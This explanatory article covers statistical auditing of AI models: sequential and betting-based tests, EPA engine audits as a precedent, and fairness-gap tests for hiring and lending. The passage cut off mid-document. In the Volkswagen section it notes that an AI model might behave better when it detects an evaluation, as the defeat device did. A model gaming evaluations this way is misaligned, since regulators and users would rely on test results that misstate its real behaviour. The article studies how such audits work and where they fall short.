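# Enforcing requirements on AI models through sequential testing

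## What a regulator has to decide, and a test that can stop at any time

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics in which an analyst examines data as they arrive and stops once they suffice for a conclusion. It can help regulators check artificial intelligence models. A company, the *provider*, offers a model to the public, and a law, licence or contract imposes a *requirement* on the model's behaviour, such as a ceiling on the share of harmful answers or on the gap in approval rates between two groups of loan applicants. The regulator has to find out whether the model meets the requirement, and often can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Each query takes time or money, the answers vary, and no finite number of queries removes all doubt. A good procedure can still cap the probability of a wrong verdict, and a sequential one can do so without fixing the number of queries beforehand.

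Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this kind of contact *black-box access*. The auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs, but doesn't see the weights, code or training data. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components. They think the law should grant auditors at least this much access, because most other kinds reveal less about the product on sale. Two models with the same training data or the same architecture can behave quite differently, whereas an answer to a query is evidence about the model that produced it. Black-box access also misses some things, such as the developer's intentions.

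A regulator can enforce a requirement this way only if it concerns what queries reveal. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. Someone scores each answer, say 1 for unacceptable and 0 for acceptable. If the regulator draws inputs at random from a named population, the scores follow a probability distribution, called the model's *evidence distribution* on that population. A requirement is a function that assigns 1 to every evidence distribution that satisfies it and 0 to every other. With yes-or-no scores, the failure rate p determines the whole distribution. The requirement "at most 5% unacceptable answers" equals 1 when p ≤ 0.05 and 0 otherwise.

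Under this definition, two models with the same evidence distribution must get the same verdict, however different they are inside. The requirement must also state the population it covers. A model that fails on 3% of everyday questions may fail on a much larger share of medical ones, so a regulator cannot test a ceiling on failures until the population is specified. Even then, the regulator sees only a sample from the evidence distribution, and a model that looks compliant on one sample may look non-compliant on the next. Repeated testing cannot enforce every function that meets this definition, as a later section explains.

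### Who has to prove what

Statisticians handle this uncertainty with a hypothesis test, which presumes that a statement, the *null hypothesis*, is true until the data count strongly enough against it. They also fix in advance an *error limit*, written α (alpha), which is the highest allowed probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Cen and Alur observe that choosing a null hypothesis is like setting a presumption in law, because whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence.

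We write g(f) for the amount by which a model f exceeds what the requirement allows, so f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the 5% ceiling, g(f) = p − 0.05. A *test for violation* has g(f) ≤ 0 as its null hypothesis, so the provider counts as compliant unless the regulator shows otherwise. A *test for compliance* has g(f) > 0 as its null hypothesis, so the provider counts as non-compliant until the answers show that the model is within the ceiling.

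The error limit α protects providers in a test for violation and users in a test for compliance. In a test for violation, a false rejection means a fine or a ban for a provider that did nothing wrong, and α caps how often that happens. It does not cap how often a violating model stays on the market because the regulator ran out of queries. In a test for compliance, a false rejection means that the regulator approves a model that breaks the rule, to the detriment of its users. Here α caps how often that happens, but not how often a compliant provider fails to get approval. Singh and colleagues describe the aim of regulation as keeping non-compliant providers out of the market and compliant ones in. A single test guarantees only one of these at a stated error rate, and the other depends on how many queries the regulator can make.

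Environmental regulators have long faced this choice. They can treat a site as contaminated until samples show it is clean, or the reverse. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide to assessing data (EPA, 2015) has a section on "proof of safety" versus "proof of hazard".

Laws on AI do not always specify the null hypothesis. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit, and the city's rules ask for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant". As Cen and Alur point out, the rules do not name a null hypothesis. If the tool is presumed unbiased, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible, since a small amount of data rarely overturns a presumption. If the tool is presumed biased, the employer has good reason to release more. A result is significant only if it rejects the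 null hypothesis, so a fair tool that is presumed fair cannot pass "significantly", no matter how much data the employer releases. An auditor who took the rule literally and kept collecting data until the result was significant would eventually get such a result even for a fair tool, because each repeated test is another chance for a false positive.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

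The usual tool is the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as unfavourable to the null hypothesis as the observed data, if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below α. If the sample size is chosen in advance, this rule keeps the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis at or below α.

Suppose a regulator computes a p-value after every answer and stops at the first one below 5%. Each look adds another chance of a false rejection. If the looks were independent, fourteen of them would make a false rejection more likely than not (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51). Successive looks share most of their data, so the true probability rises more slowly, but it still passes 5%. For a model whose failure rate is exactly at the ceiling, the gap between observed and permitted failures, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating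 and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that in most typical settings the probability of an eventual false rejection is 1. They think a ban on peeking is hopeless, because nobody can enforce it and the wish to stop early is reasonable. A regulator has an even stronger reason to stop early, because people keep using the model while the test runs.

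In one of their examples, someone tests whether a coin is biased towards heads by tossing it eight times, and gets heads, heads, tails and then five heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. The tosses are the same, but whether the result is significant at the 5% level depends on what the experimenter planned. A provider's lawyers could reasonably ask what the regulator would have done if the last answer had gone the other way, and with an ordinary p-value the regulator's reply would change the result.

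### Betting against the null hypothesis

The remedy starts from the likelihood ratio, which Wald (1945) put at the centre of the field in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The tester chooses a specific alternative to the null hypothesis. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of that observation under the alternative by its probability under the null, and multiplies the result into a running product. Wald's rule is to reject the null when the product rises above an upper threshold, accept it when the product falls below a lower one, and keep sampling in between.

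Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of samples a test needs. Ramdas and Wang test whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error held at 5%. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. In their simulations, a version of Wald's rule with thresholds of 20 and 0.05 needed an average of about 138 tosses when the coin was fair and about 139 when it landed heads 60% of the time. It needed only 76 for a coin with a 65% chance of heads, but about 235 for one at 55%, halfway between the two hypotheses.

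The running product can also be read as the capital of someone who bets against the null hypothesis, starting with 1. Before each answer arrives, she names what one unit of stake will pay for a failure and what it will pay for a success. The payouts may not be negative, and they must average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so that the bet is never better than fair. A score with these two properties is an *e-value*. The name dates from about 2020, but likelihood ratios have always had both properties. She stakes her whole capital on every answer, so after t answers she holds the product of t payouts. This running capital is called the *wealth process*, a test supermartingale or, more generally, an e-process. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to audits. Its bettor suspects that a model treats groups unequally, and growth in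 her wealth is evidence that she is right.

If the null hypothesis is true, the game is at best fair, so she should not expect her wealth to grow. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (*Ville's inequality*). The regulator therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

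To prove this, suppose the bettor stops as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, or after n answers if it has not. Every bet is at best fair, whatever happened before it, so choosing when to stop cannot raise her expected final wealth above 1. Let π be the probability that she reaches 1/α within n answers. She then holds at least 1/α, and otherwise at least 0, so her expected final wealth is at least π/α. Therefore π/α ≤ 1, and so π ≤ α. The bound does not depend on n, so it holds however long the game goes on.

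A test with this guarantee is *anytime-valid*, meaning that its error limit holds no matter when or why testing stops. The regulator may stop because the money ran out, the answers look alarming, or a news report came out. A second authority may look at the results so far, continue the test, and multiply its own wealth into the total. The guarantee assumes a complete record. If someone drops the first few successes from the file, or repeats the whole audit several times and reports the worst run, Ramdas and Wang say that no statistical method can correct for this.

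### A worked example: at most 5% unacceptable answers

Suppose the ceiling is a 5% failure rate and α = 0.05. To test for violation, the bettor has to pick an alternative, say that the model fails 10% of the time. A failure then multiplies her wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average payout is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the average is below 1, so one calculation at the ceiling covers every compliant model.

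To test for compliance, she bets on a failure rate below the ceiling, say 2%. Each failure now multiplies her wealth by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.032. The bet is again fair for a model exactly at the 5% ceiling, and worse than fair for any model above it.

To see how long each test takes, use logarithms, because wealth multiplies and logarithms add. For a model that really fails 10% of the time, the logarithm of wealth in the test for violation grows per query by an average of

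0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.06931 − 0.04866 = 0.02065.

The target is ln 20 ≈ 2.996, and 2.996/0.02065 ≈ 145 queries. For a model that fails 2% of the time, the growth in the test for compliance is

0.02 × ln 0.4 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ −0.01833 + 0.03047 = 0.01214,

which gives about 247 queries.

| | Test for violation | Test for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | failure rate at most 5% | failure rate above 5% |
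| The bettor's alternative | 10% | 2% |
| Wealth after a failure | × 2 | × 0.4 |
| Wealth after a success | × 0.947 | × 1.032 |
| Fastest possible rejection | 5 failures in a row | 97 successes in a row |
| Approximate queries if the bet is right | 145 | 247 |

These figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which wealth jumps past 20. In the test for violation, the last step always doubles the wealth, so the final wealth is between 20 and 40 and the true average is between 145 and 179 queries. In the test for compliance, the last step adds only about 3%, so the correction is at most three queries. Single runs also vary widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 130 queries in the test for violation, so a regulator who plans for exactly 145 queries will often run out before the test reaches a conclusion.

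If the bettor has guessed the rate correctly, no other test can be much faster in the long run. The growth rate of 0.02065 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between a 10% failure rate and a 5% one. Ramdas and Wang prove that no wealth process against the 5% rate can sustain faster growth. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) gives the corresponding bound on waiting times. As α shrinks, the number of queries needed by a test that keeps the error limit is at least about ln(1/α) divided by the smallest divergence between the true distribution and any distribution in the null hypothesis.

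The regulator can run both tests on the same answers without splitting α between them. The model either complies or does not, so only one of the two null hypotheses is true, and only the test of that hypothesis can produce a false rejection. At any moment, the result is violation, compliance, or not yet decided.

A regulator should not try to save effort by running only the test for violation and clearing the provider when wealth falls to 0.05, as Wald's lower threshold would suggest. Low wealth in this test is evidence that the model fails less than 10% of the time, but such a model can still exceed the 5% limit. For example, if a model fails 7% of the time, the average payout of the 10% bet is about 1.02, but the logarithm of wealth, which determines long-run growth, falls by about 0.002 per query on average. Wealth will therefore eventually fall to 0.05 unless a chance run of failures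 raises it to 20 first. The logarithm grows on average only if the failure rate is above about 7.2%. Similarly, the wealth from the 2% bet shrinks in the long run when a compliant model fails more than about 3.3% of the time.

So a fixed bet does not have *power one*, the property that a test is certain to reject a false null hypothesis eventually. To get it, the bettor can estimate the failure rate from the answers so far and bet on that estimate, or she can divide her starting capital among many bets, so that the successful ones come to make up most of her capital. Either way, the error limit still holds if she places each bet before she sees the answer and, in the test for violation, never bets on a rate below 5%.

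*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit with the same three outcomes, but uses a generalised likelihood ratio. After each answer, this ratio compares the best-fitting violating model with the best-fitting compliant one, and both fits include the answer just received. This amounts to placing a bet after seeing the result, so the ratio is not an e-value. The paper therefore treats its stopping thresholds as working rules and claims no exact error guarantee for them. In its experiments, models close to the permitted limit often stayed undecided within a realistic number of queries. Valid betting does not solve this problem, because evidence builds slowly near the limit under any method.

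### The price of being free to stop

A test that stays valid under any stopping rule usually loses some power, meaning the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis within a given sample. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, measure the loss on 100 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3 and a null hypothesis of 0. The conventional test rejects 91% of the time. Wald's likelihood ratio rejects 79% of the time when the true mean is built in, and a version that estimates the mean from the data rejects 47% of the time. Chugg and colleagues recover some of the loss by letting an auditor who has run out of budget draw one random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if wealth is at least U/α. In Koning and van Meer's example, a final draw like this raises the likelihood ratio's rejection rate from 79% to 84%, but a regulator would probably struggle to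 defend a fine that depended on a random number.

The loss also appears in the 5% example. With a budget of exactly 200 queries, the conventional test finds a violation at 16 or more failures, which a model at the ceiling reaches 4.4% of the time. With 16 failures in 200 queries, the bettor has a wealth of about 3.1. She would need 19 failures to finish with wealth above 20.

Koning and van Meer argue that the loss is avoidable. They take any conventional test with a fixed maximum sample and, after each observation, compute the probability under the null hypothesis that the test will end in rejection, given the data so far. This probability is anytime-valid, and at the end it matches the conventional test's verdict, so no power is lost. If the test counts failures, a regulator with a maximum sample of 200 may stop and reject at the sixteenth failure, because no later answer can change the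 verdict.

The regulator must commit to the budget of 200 queries from the start and cannot extend the test once it is spent. A model with 15 failures at query 200 has survived for good, whereas the bettor can continue to query 300 with whatever wealth she has. Before the budget runs out, the regulator can change course by using the running probability as the error limit of a new test. If that probability is 0.4 after 150 queries, the regulator may abandon the original plan and start a new test with an error limit of 40%, and the whole procedure still respects the original 5% limit. The fixed-budget test is probably better for an authority that knows its budget, while the wealth process is a more natural fit for one that intends to keep monitoring a model for as long as it is on sale.

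## Engine emission audits: a sequential test already in law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a sequential test to enforce emission standards for decades. In a *selective enforcement audit*, new engines from a production line are tested one at a time. After each test, the number of failures so far determines whether the product line passes, fails, or needs another engine tested. The manufacturer corresponds to the AI provider and the emission standard to the requirement, and the EPA judges a whole product line from at most 60 engines. The current rules for a wide range of engines and equipment are in Part 1068 of Title 40 of the federal regulations (eCFR's *Selective Enforcement Auditing*, from the government's online edition). The tables for cars, in eCFR's *Sampling Plans for Selective Enforcement Auditing of Light-Duty Vehicles*, date from 1984, and the two sets of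 rules use the same numbers for the largest product lines.

### How an audit runs

A manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity to sell an engine in the United States. The EPA issues one for each *family*, a group of engines with similar design and emissions. To start an audit, the EPA sends the manufacturer a signed test order that specifies the family, the plant or port the engines must come from, the procedure and rate for picking them, and the test cycle. The EPA may also pick the engines itself. A manufacturer can submit a list of families it would prefer the EPA to audit, and the EPA must consider the list but need not follow it.

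The manufacturer pays for the tests and usually runs them, testing at least two engines a day for most engine sizes. It must test the engines in the order they were selected, so it cannot put the cleanest ones first. It may not repair or adjust a selected engine unless it routinely does the same to every engine in the family, the rules specifically allow the change, or the EPA agrees beforehand. An engine fails if its emissions of any regulated pollutant, adjusted for wear over its working life, exceed the standard.

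If the family fails the audit, the EPA may suspend its certificate after at least 15 days, and the manufacturer may ask for a hearing. During a suspension, the manufacturer can sell newly built engines only if it tests every one and shows that it complies, or if the EPA conditionally reinstates the certificate. The EPA may agree to reinstate it if the manufacturer promises to recall the engines and fix them at its own expense if they turn out not to comply. To have the suspension lifted permanently, the manufacturer must explain the failure, propose a remedy and supply test data from remedied engines. If the remedy is inadequate or requires a new design, the EPA may revoke the certificate.

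### The pass and fail numbers

The engine family's projected annual sales determine a code letter, and each letter has its own table. Under letter AA, for sales of 20 to 50, a family can pass after as few as three engines or fail after as few as five, and the test always ends by the twentieth. Under letter D, for sales of 500 or more, a family can pass after as few as five engines or fail after as few as six, and the test ends by the sixtieth. These are some of the rows for letter D.

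| Engines tested so far | Family passes if failures are at most | Family fails if failures are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | (no fail possible yet) |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 30 | 13 | 19 |
| 40 | 18 | 24 |
| 50 | 24 | 30 |
| 59 | 28 | 33 |
| 60 | 32 | 33 |

If one of the first five engines fails, the count is above the pass number of 0, so testing continues. If the sixth and seventh engines are clean, the family passes with one failure in seven. If the count stays between the pass and fail numbers, testing continues up to engine 60, when every possible count is either a pass or a fail. At that point, a family with 32 failures, or 53% of the sample, still passes. The manufacturer keeps a separate count for each pollutant. The family passes once it has passed for all of them and fails as soon as it fails for one.

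The regulation bases these numbers on an "acceptable quality level" of 40%. In sampling inspection, this term means the highest average share of failing items that still counts as satisfactory for a production line. The 40% applies only to the verdict on the engine family. Any individual engine that fails its test automatically loses certificate coverage until the manufacturer fixes it and shows in a retest that it complies.

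Forty per cent is less lax than it sounds, because engines from the same line vary. If a manufacturer aimed its average engine exactly at the standard, and emissions varied symmetrically around that average, half of its engines would fail. With a normal distribution, a 40% failure share puts the average about a quarter of a standard deviation below the limit. The audit therefore checks roughly whether the average engine is a little cleaner than the standard. That is reasonable for air quality, because total pollution depends on the average, but it would be a poor model for a requirement where each failure does serious harm.

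### How often a family passes

A family's chance of passing can be calculated from the table if engines fail independently. If exactly 40% of a family's engines would fail, the probability that the first five all pass, which ends the audit with a pass, is 0.6^5, or about 8%. To pass at engine seven, the family needs exactly one failure, and it must be among the first five, or the audit would already have ended. There are five such sequences, with a total probability of 5 × 0.4 × 0.6^6, or about 9%. Another 15% of these families pass at engine eight. Only 0.4% (0.4^6) fail by then, because failing that early requires six failures in a row from the start.

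Carrying the calculation on to engine 60 gives the following results for letter D.

| Share of engines in the family that would fail | Probability that the family passes | Average number of engines tested |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | 11 |
| 40% | 96% | 17 |
| 50% | 70% | 26 |
| 60% | 23% | 25 |
| 70% | 3% | 17 |

This is a test for violation. Its null hypothesis is that at most 40% of the family's engines would fail, and the chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis is limited to about 4%. The test protects manufacturers much better than the public, since a family in which half the engines would fail still passes 70% of the time.

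Two further provisions favour the manufacturer. After a fail decision, it may retest its engines, up to three tests each, as long as it tests all of them equally often. The EPA has no such right after a pass. A manufacturer with sales between 20 and 50 may also choose between letters AA and A, and may switch during the audit. A manufacturer that can choose the rule after seeing some results can sometimes avoid a fail, so the true error rate at 40% is lower than the tables imply, and bad families pass more often.

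### How the guarantee differs from an anytime-valid one

Letter D's fail numbers are close to those of a betting test. A bettor who backs a failure rate of 60% against one of 40% multiplies her wealth by 1.5 for each failing engine and by two-thirds for each clean one, so her wealth depends only on the difference between the two counts. A family that fails under letter D has seven to nine more failing engines than clean ones, except when it fails at engine 6 or 60. The bettor then has between 17 and 38 times her starting wealth, while the threshold for a 5% error limit is 20 times.

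The 4% error rate already accounts for checking the count after every engine, and the EPA may stop testing at any time. Stopping early cannot hurt a compliant manufacturer, because it can only prevent a fail. But the guarantee covers a single audit of at most 60 engines. If the EPA audited a family at the 40% level every year and started from zero each time, at least one fail would be more likely than not by the seventeenth audit. The EPA also cannot extend an audit that ends at 32 failures in 60, whereas the bettor, with a wealth of about 5 at that point, could continue.

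The pass numbers carry no such guarantee. Under letter D, a family usually passes when clean engines outnumber failures by about four, at which point the bettor's wealth is about 0.2. The previous section advised against clearing a provider because of low wealth in a test for violation, and the risk is clear here, since a family with a 50% failure share still passes 70% of the time. For a pass to count as proof of compliance, the EPA would have to run a test for compliance instead.

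### Volkswagen and the test cycle

All of these probabilities concern an engine's result on the prescribed test. For cars, the main test is the Federal Test Procedure, in which the car drives on rollers in a laboratory for 1,874 seconds, following a fixed sequence of speeds printed in the regulations. Five standard cycles cover city traffic, highways, hot days, cold days and aggressive driving. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2018) describes how Volkswagen exploited them.

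Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected when a standard test cycle was running. The software left the emission controls fully on during the test but switched off key parts of them in normal driving. US regulations call this a *defeat device*, meaning a design feature that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably be expected to meet. Manufacturers may use features that alter the controls if they disclose and can justify them, for instance as protection against engine damage, but Volkswagen did not disclose its software.

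Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars in use, and the EPA learned of the problem from the university's 2014 study. The highest reading was 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to Green Car Reports. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) reports that the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, followed up with rigorous tests. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling cars with 2.0-litre engines that emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal use. In November it made a similar accusation about 3.0-litre engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 580,000 vehicles, according to Shepardson's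 Reuters article, *EPA watchdog to review emissions testing checks after VW case*. By January 2017 the US Justice Department's case had cost the company $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, and prosecutors had indicted six of its executives and employees.

Volkswagen cheated on certification tests, which used the same standard cycles as selective enforcement audits. The EPA had largely stopped auditing cars on the production line by then, but an audit on those cycles would not have caught the cheating either. If every car in a family meets the emission limits on the cycle but exceeds them on the road, then under letter D the first five cars pass and the audit ends, with the smallest sample the table allows. That verdict is correct for the cycle, and so are the error rates in the table above. Testing 5,000 cars or using an anytime-valid test would give the same result, because the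 cars never fail on the cycle.

An audit picks ordinary engines from production, so its sample represents the engines well, but it tests all of them under conditions the manufacturer knows in advance. In the terms of the previous section, the EPA learned the evidence distribution for one population of inputs, the standard test cycles, and mistakenly drew a conclusion about another, everyday driving. Volkswagen had deliberately made its cars perform differently in the two. An AI model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation creates the same problem, which the section on the European Commission's powers discusses.

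The EPA gave the Inspector General three reasons for missing the fraud: diesels were too small a share of cars to merit special attention, Volkswagen had concealed the software, and the agency relied on standard test cycles, so it could not detect a device designed around them. The last reason is the most telling, because the EPA had long known about defeat devices. It issued its first guidance against them in 1972, and Volkswagen failed to disclose two on about 25,000 cars of the 1973 model year. In the 1990s, after defeat devices turned up in many heavy diesel engines, the EPA and California introduced limits on truck emissions in real use, along with portable equipment to measure them, as He and Jin recount. The EPA continued to test cars only in the laboratory.

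After 2015 the EPA added special testing, which uses altered versions of the standard cycles, new cycles, and portable equipment on the road. It warned manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions they could reasonably expect in normal use. A device that recognises one published speed sequence is of little help to a manufacturer in a test the device's designer could not foresee. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that special testing was the key control against such devices. Special testing still covers only the conditions the EPA thinks to try, and the Inspector General describes the assurance it provides as reasonable but not absolute.

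### How much the EPA uses the audit today

The audits seem to have worked mainly as a deterrent. He and Jin describe how, from the 1970s, EPA engineers arrived at car plants without notice and had the manufacturer test a sample of new vehicles. A failed audit could halt production and lead to a recall, so manufacturers began testing thousands of cars a year to find problems before the EPA did. Failures became rare, and in 1981 the EPA started to rely more on the manufacturers' own tests. In the 2000s it stopped auditing cars except where it suspected fraud, so that it could spend its money on vehicles already on the road.

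The audit is still used on a small scale for other engines. *EPA vehicle and engine compliance* (Blubaugh, 2021), a presentation by one of the agency's directors, reports that the EPA carried out 91 field inspections across all sectors between 2014 and 2017, of which 16 were selective enforcement audits. That is an average of four audits a year, while the EPA issues about 600 certificates to makers of cars and light trucks alone. The inspectors also found faulty measurement software, poor calibration, missing records and test fuel that did not meet the specification. No choice of pass and fail numbers can correct for faults like these, because they corrupt the individual results being counted.

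No later figures seem to be public. As of March 2025, the most recent report listed in the EPA's *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* covered 2014 to 2017. The EPA says in its 2025 filing *Emissions Certification and Compliance Requirements for Nonroad Spark-Ignition Engines (Renewal)* that it "performs SEAs sparingly", when it has reason to think a particular manufacturer needs one. Manufacturers now do most of the routine checking of these petrol engines. Many must test a random sample from the production line every quarter, up to 1% of output, and report the results with a cumulative-sum analysis, another sequential method. The EPA uses its own audits partly to verify that manufacturers' test data are reliable.

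## A limit on the gap between groups in automated decisions

An engine audit measures one failure rate, but requirements on automated decisions often compare two rates. For example, a rule for lenders might allow the approval rates for men and women to differ by at most five percentage points. The *gap* is the first group's approval rate minus the second's, and the *tolerance*, written ε (epsilon), is the largest difference allowed. A model complies if its gap is between −ε and +ε. Because the gap can exceed the tolerance in either direction, a test for compliance is harder to build than a test for a ceiling on failures, and it leaves a loophole that a test for a ceiling does not.

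### Figures without a limit

New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring law from the first section, requires employers to publish the figures such a test would use. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor computes each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the *impact ratio*. In the rule's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

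The law sets no limit on these figures. Employers need not take any specific action whatever an audit finds, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) measured all 116 bias audits they could find against the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. They found that missing demographic data could often hide a breach of the rule. No statistical test can make up for the missing data. The rule may not last, because the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026.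 The State Comptroller called enforcement in New York "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Colorado came closer to setting a tolerance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft rule for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. If a difference is statistically significant and is at least five percentage points, the insurer must find out which variables cause it. The test's null hypothesis is that there is no difference, so a small insurer with an eight-point gap could escape further testing because it has too few applicants for a significant result. The Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* waived the related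 reporting duty because the Division had not yet adopted any testing rules.

If New York set a limit of five points, the data in its example, which cover more than 2,500 applicants, would barely be enough to show that the gap is within the limit. The observed gap is one point, with a standard error of about two points, so a 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −3 to almost +5 points.

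### Betting on pairs of decisions

Chugg and colleagues take decisions in pairs, one from each group. An approval scores 1 and a refusal 0, and D is the first group's score minus the second's. D is therefore +1 if only the first applicant gets approval, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both get the same answer. To test the null hypothesis that the two approval rates are equal, the bettor receives

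1 + λD

for each unit of wealth. She picks λ (lambda), the size and direction of her bet, before she sees the pair. As long as λ stays between −1 and 1, the payout cannot be negative. If the two rates are equal, D averages zero, so the payout averages exactly 1 whatever λ she picked. With λ = 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% when only the first applicant gets approval, shrinks by 20% when only the second does, and otherwise stays the same.

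The bettor does not need to know either approval rate, because only the gap affects the average. The same payout works if the model returns a score between 0 and 1. It also works for *equal opportunity*, which compares approval rates only among people who deserved approval, such as borrowers who would have repaid. In that case, she draws her pairs from those people.

If she knew the gap, her best λ would be approximately the gap divided by the average of D². For approval rates of 55% and 45% that is about 0.2. Since she does not know it, she learns λ with a rule called Online Newton Step, which starts at 0 and moves λ after each pair in the direction that would have raised the last payout. In its standard form, the rule computes z = D/(1 + λD) and adds

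2.22 × z / (1 + the sum of all z² so far)

to λ, then cuts the result off at ±1/2. If only the first applicant in the first pair gets approval, λ jumps to the cap of 1/2. If the opposite happens next, the bettor loses half her wealth and λ falls to about −0.24. The steps shrink as the sum grows, so λ settles down. Early mistakes like these cost wealth, and so time, but they do not affect the error limit.

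Chugg and colleagues prove that this test has power one. If the gap is Δ, the expected number of pairs is at most a constant times (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)), so halving the gap slightly more than quadruples the bound. In the worst case, no test of this kind can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

To allow for a tolerance ε, the bettor splits her capital in half. She bets one half that the gap exceeds +ε, with payout 1 + λ(D − ε), and the other half that it is below −ε, with payout 1 + λ(−D − ε). She rejects the null hypothesis of compliance when either half has grown by a factor of 2/α, which is 40 for α = 0.05.

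The paper reuses the learning rule that picks λ between −1/2 and 1/2, but here the regulator has to restrict λ to zero or above, because a negative λ breaks the guarantee. For a perfectly fair model, D − ε averages −ε, so a bettor with a negative λ makes money on average. Without the restriction, the learning rule would come to pick negative values, and the test would eventually reject the fair model.

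### Uneven samples and changing models

A regulator that writes its own queries can choose how to sample each group, but New York's audits must normally use historical data, which cover only the people who applied. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each score by a weight, which is how common such a person is in the population divided by the probability of sampling that person. If a region has 25% of the population but supplies 5% of the sample, each decision from it counts five times.

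Large weights could make the payout negative, so the bettor must scale down her bets, in this example by a factor of ten. The bound on the expected number of pairs grows with the square of that factor, so here it rises about a hundredfold. The slowdown seems to be much smaller in practice. In an experiment on insurance data, one sampling scheme drew 70% of people from one region and 5% from another, and the betting test still finished sooner than conventional tests on representative samples. The method requires the population shares, or at least known limits on the error in estimating them. If one group's decisions arrive faster than the other's, the bettor waits until both groups have a new decision and averages any that have accumulated.

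The payout also stays the same if the provider updates the model or the applicants change. The null hypothesis then becomes that the gap is zero at every moment. If a gap opens after n pairs and never falls below some minimum, the test is certain to detect it eventually, and the bound on the waiting time is of the same order as before, plus n. The test may miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again. A rejection means only that the model was unfair at some point, so the provider may have fixed the problem before the regulator finds it.

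### The first benchmarks

Chugg and colleagues tried the test on three datasets and averaged the main comparisons over 300 runs. They plotted the stopping times but did not tabulate them, so the last column below gives a calculated benchmark. It is the approximate number of pairs that a bettor who knew the best λ would need at α = 0.05, assuming average rates near 50%, the case that requires the most pairs.

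| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap | Pairs with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | with and without university education | 0.034 | 2,600 |
| US census | with and without eyesight problems | 0.09 | 370 |
| Health insurance | men and women | 0.061 | 800 |

The rival method was a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. When the researchers reran it after every batch of data without correction, it sometimes found unfairness sooner than the betting test, but in those cases it also rejected fair models more than half the time. When they corrected for the repeated testing by halving the error limit with each new batch, false rejections became rare, but the permutation test became slower than the betting test. In another experiment, where the census model was fair for 400 steps and then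 became unfair, the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its error limit and the betting test did not.

These experiments all tested whether the gap was exactly zero. Few regulators would require that, and with enough data the test would reject a model for a gap of a tenth of a percentage point.

### What scores add to decisions

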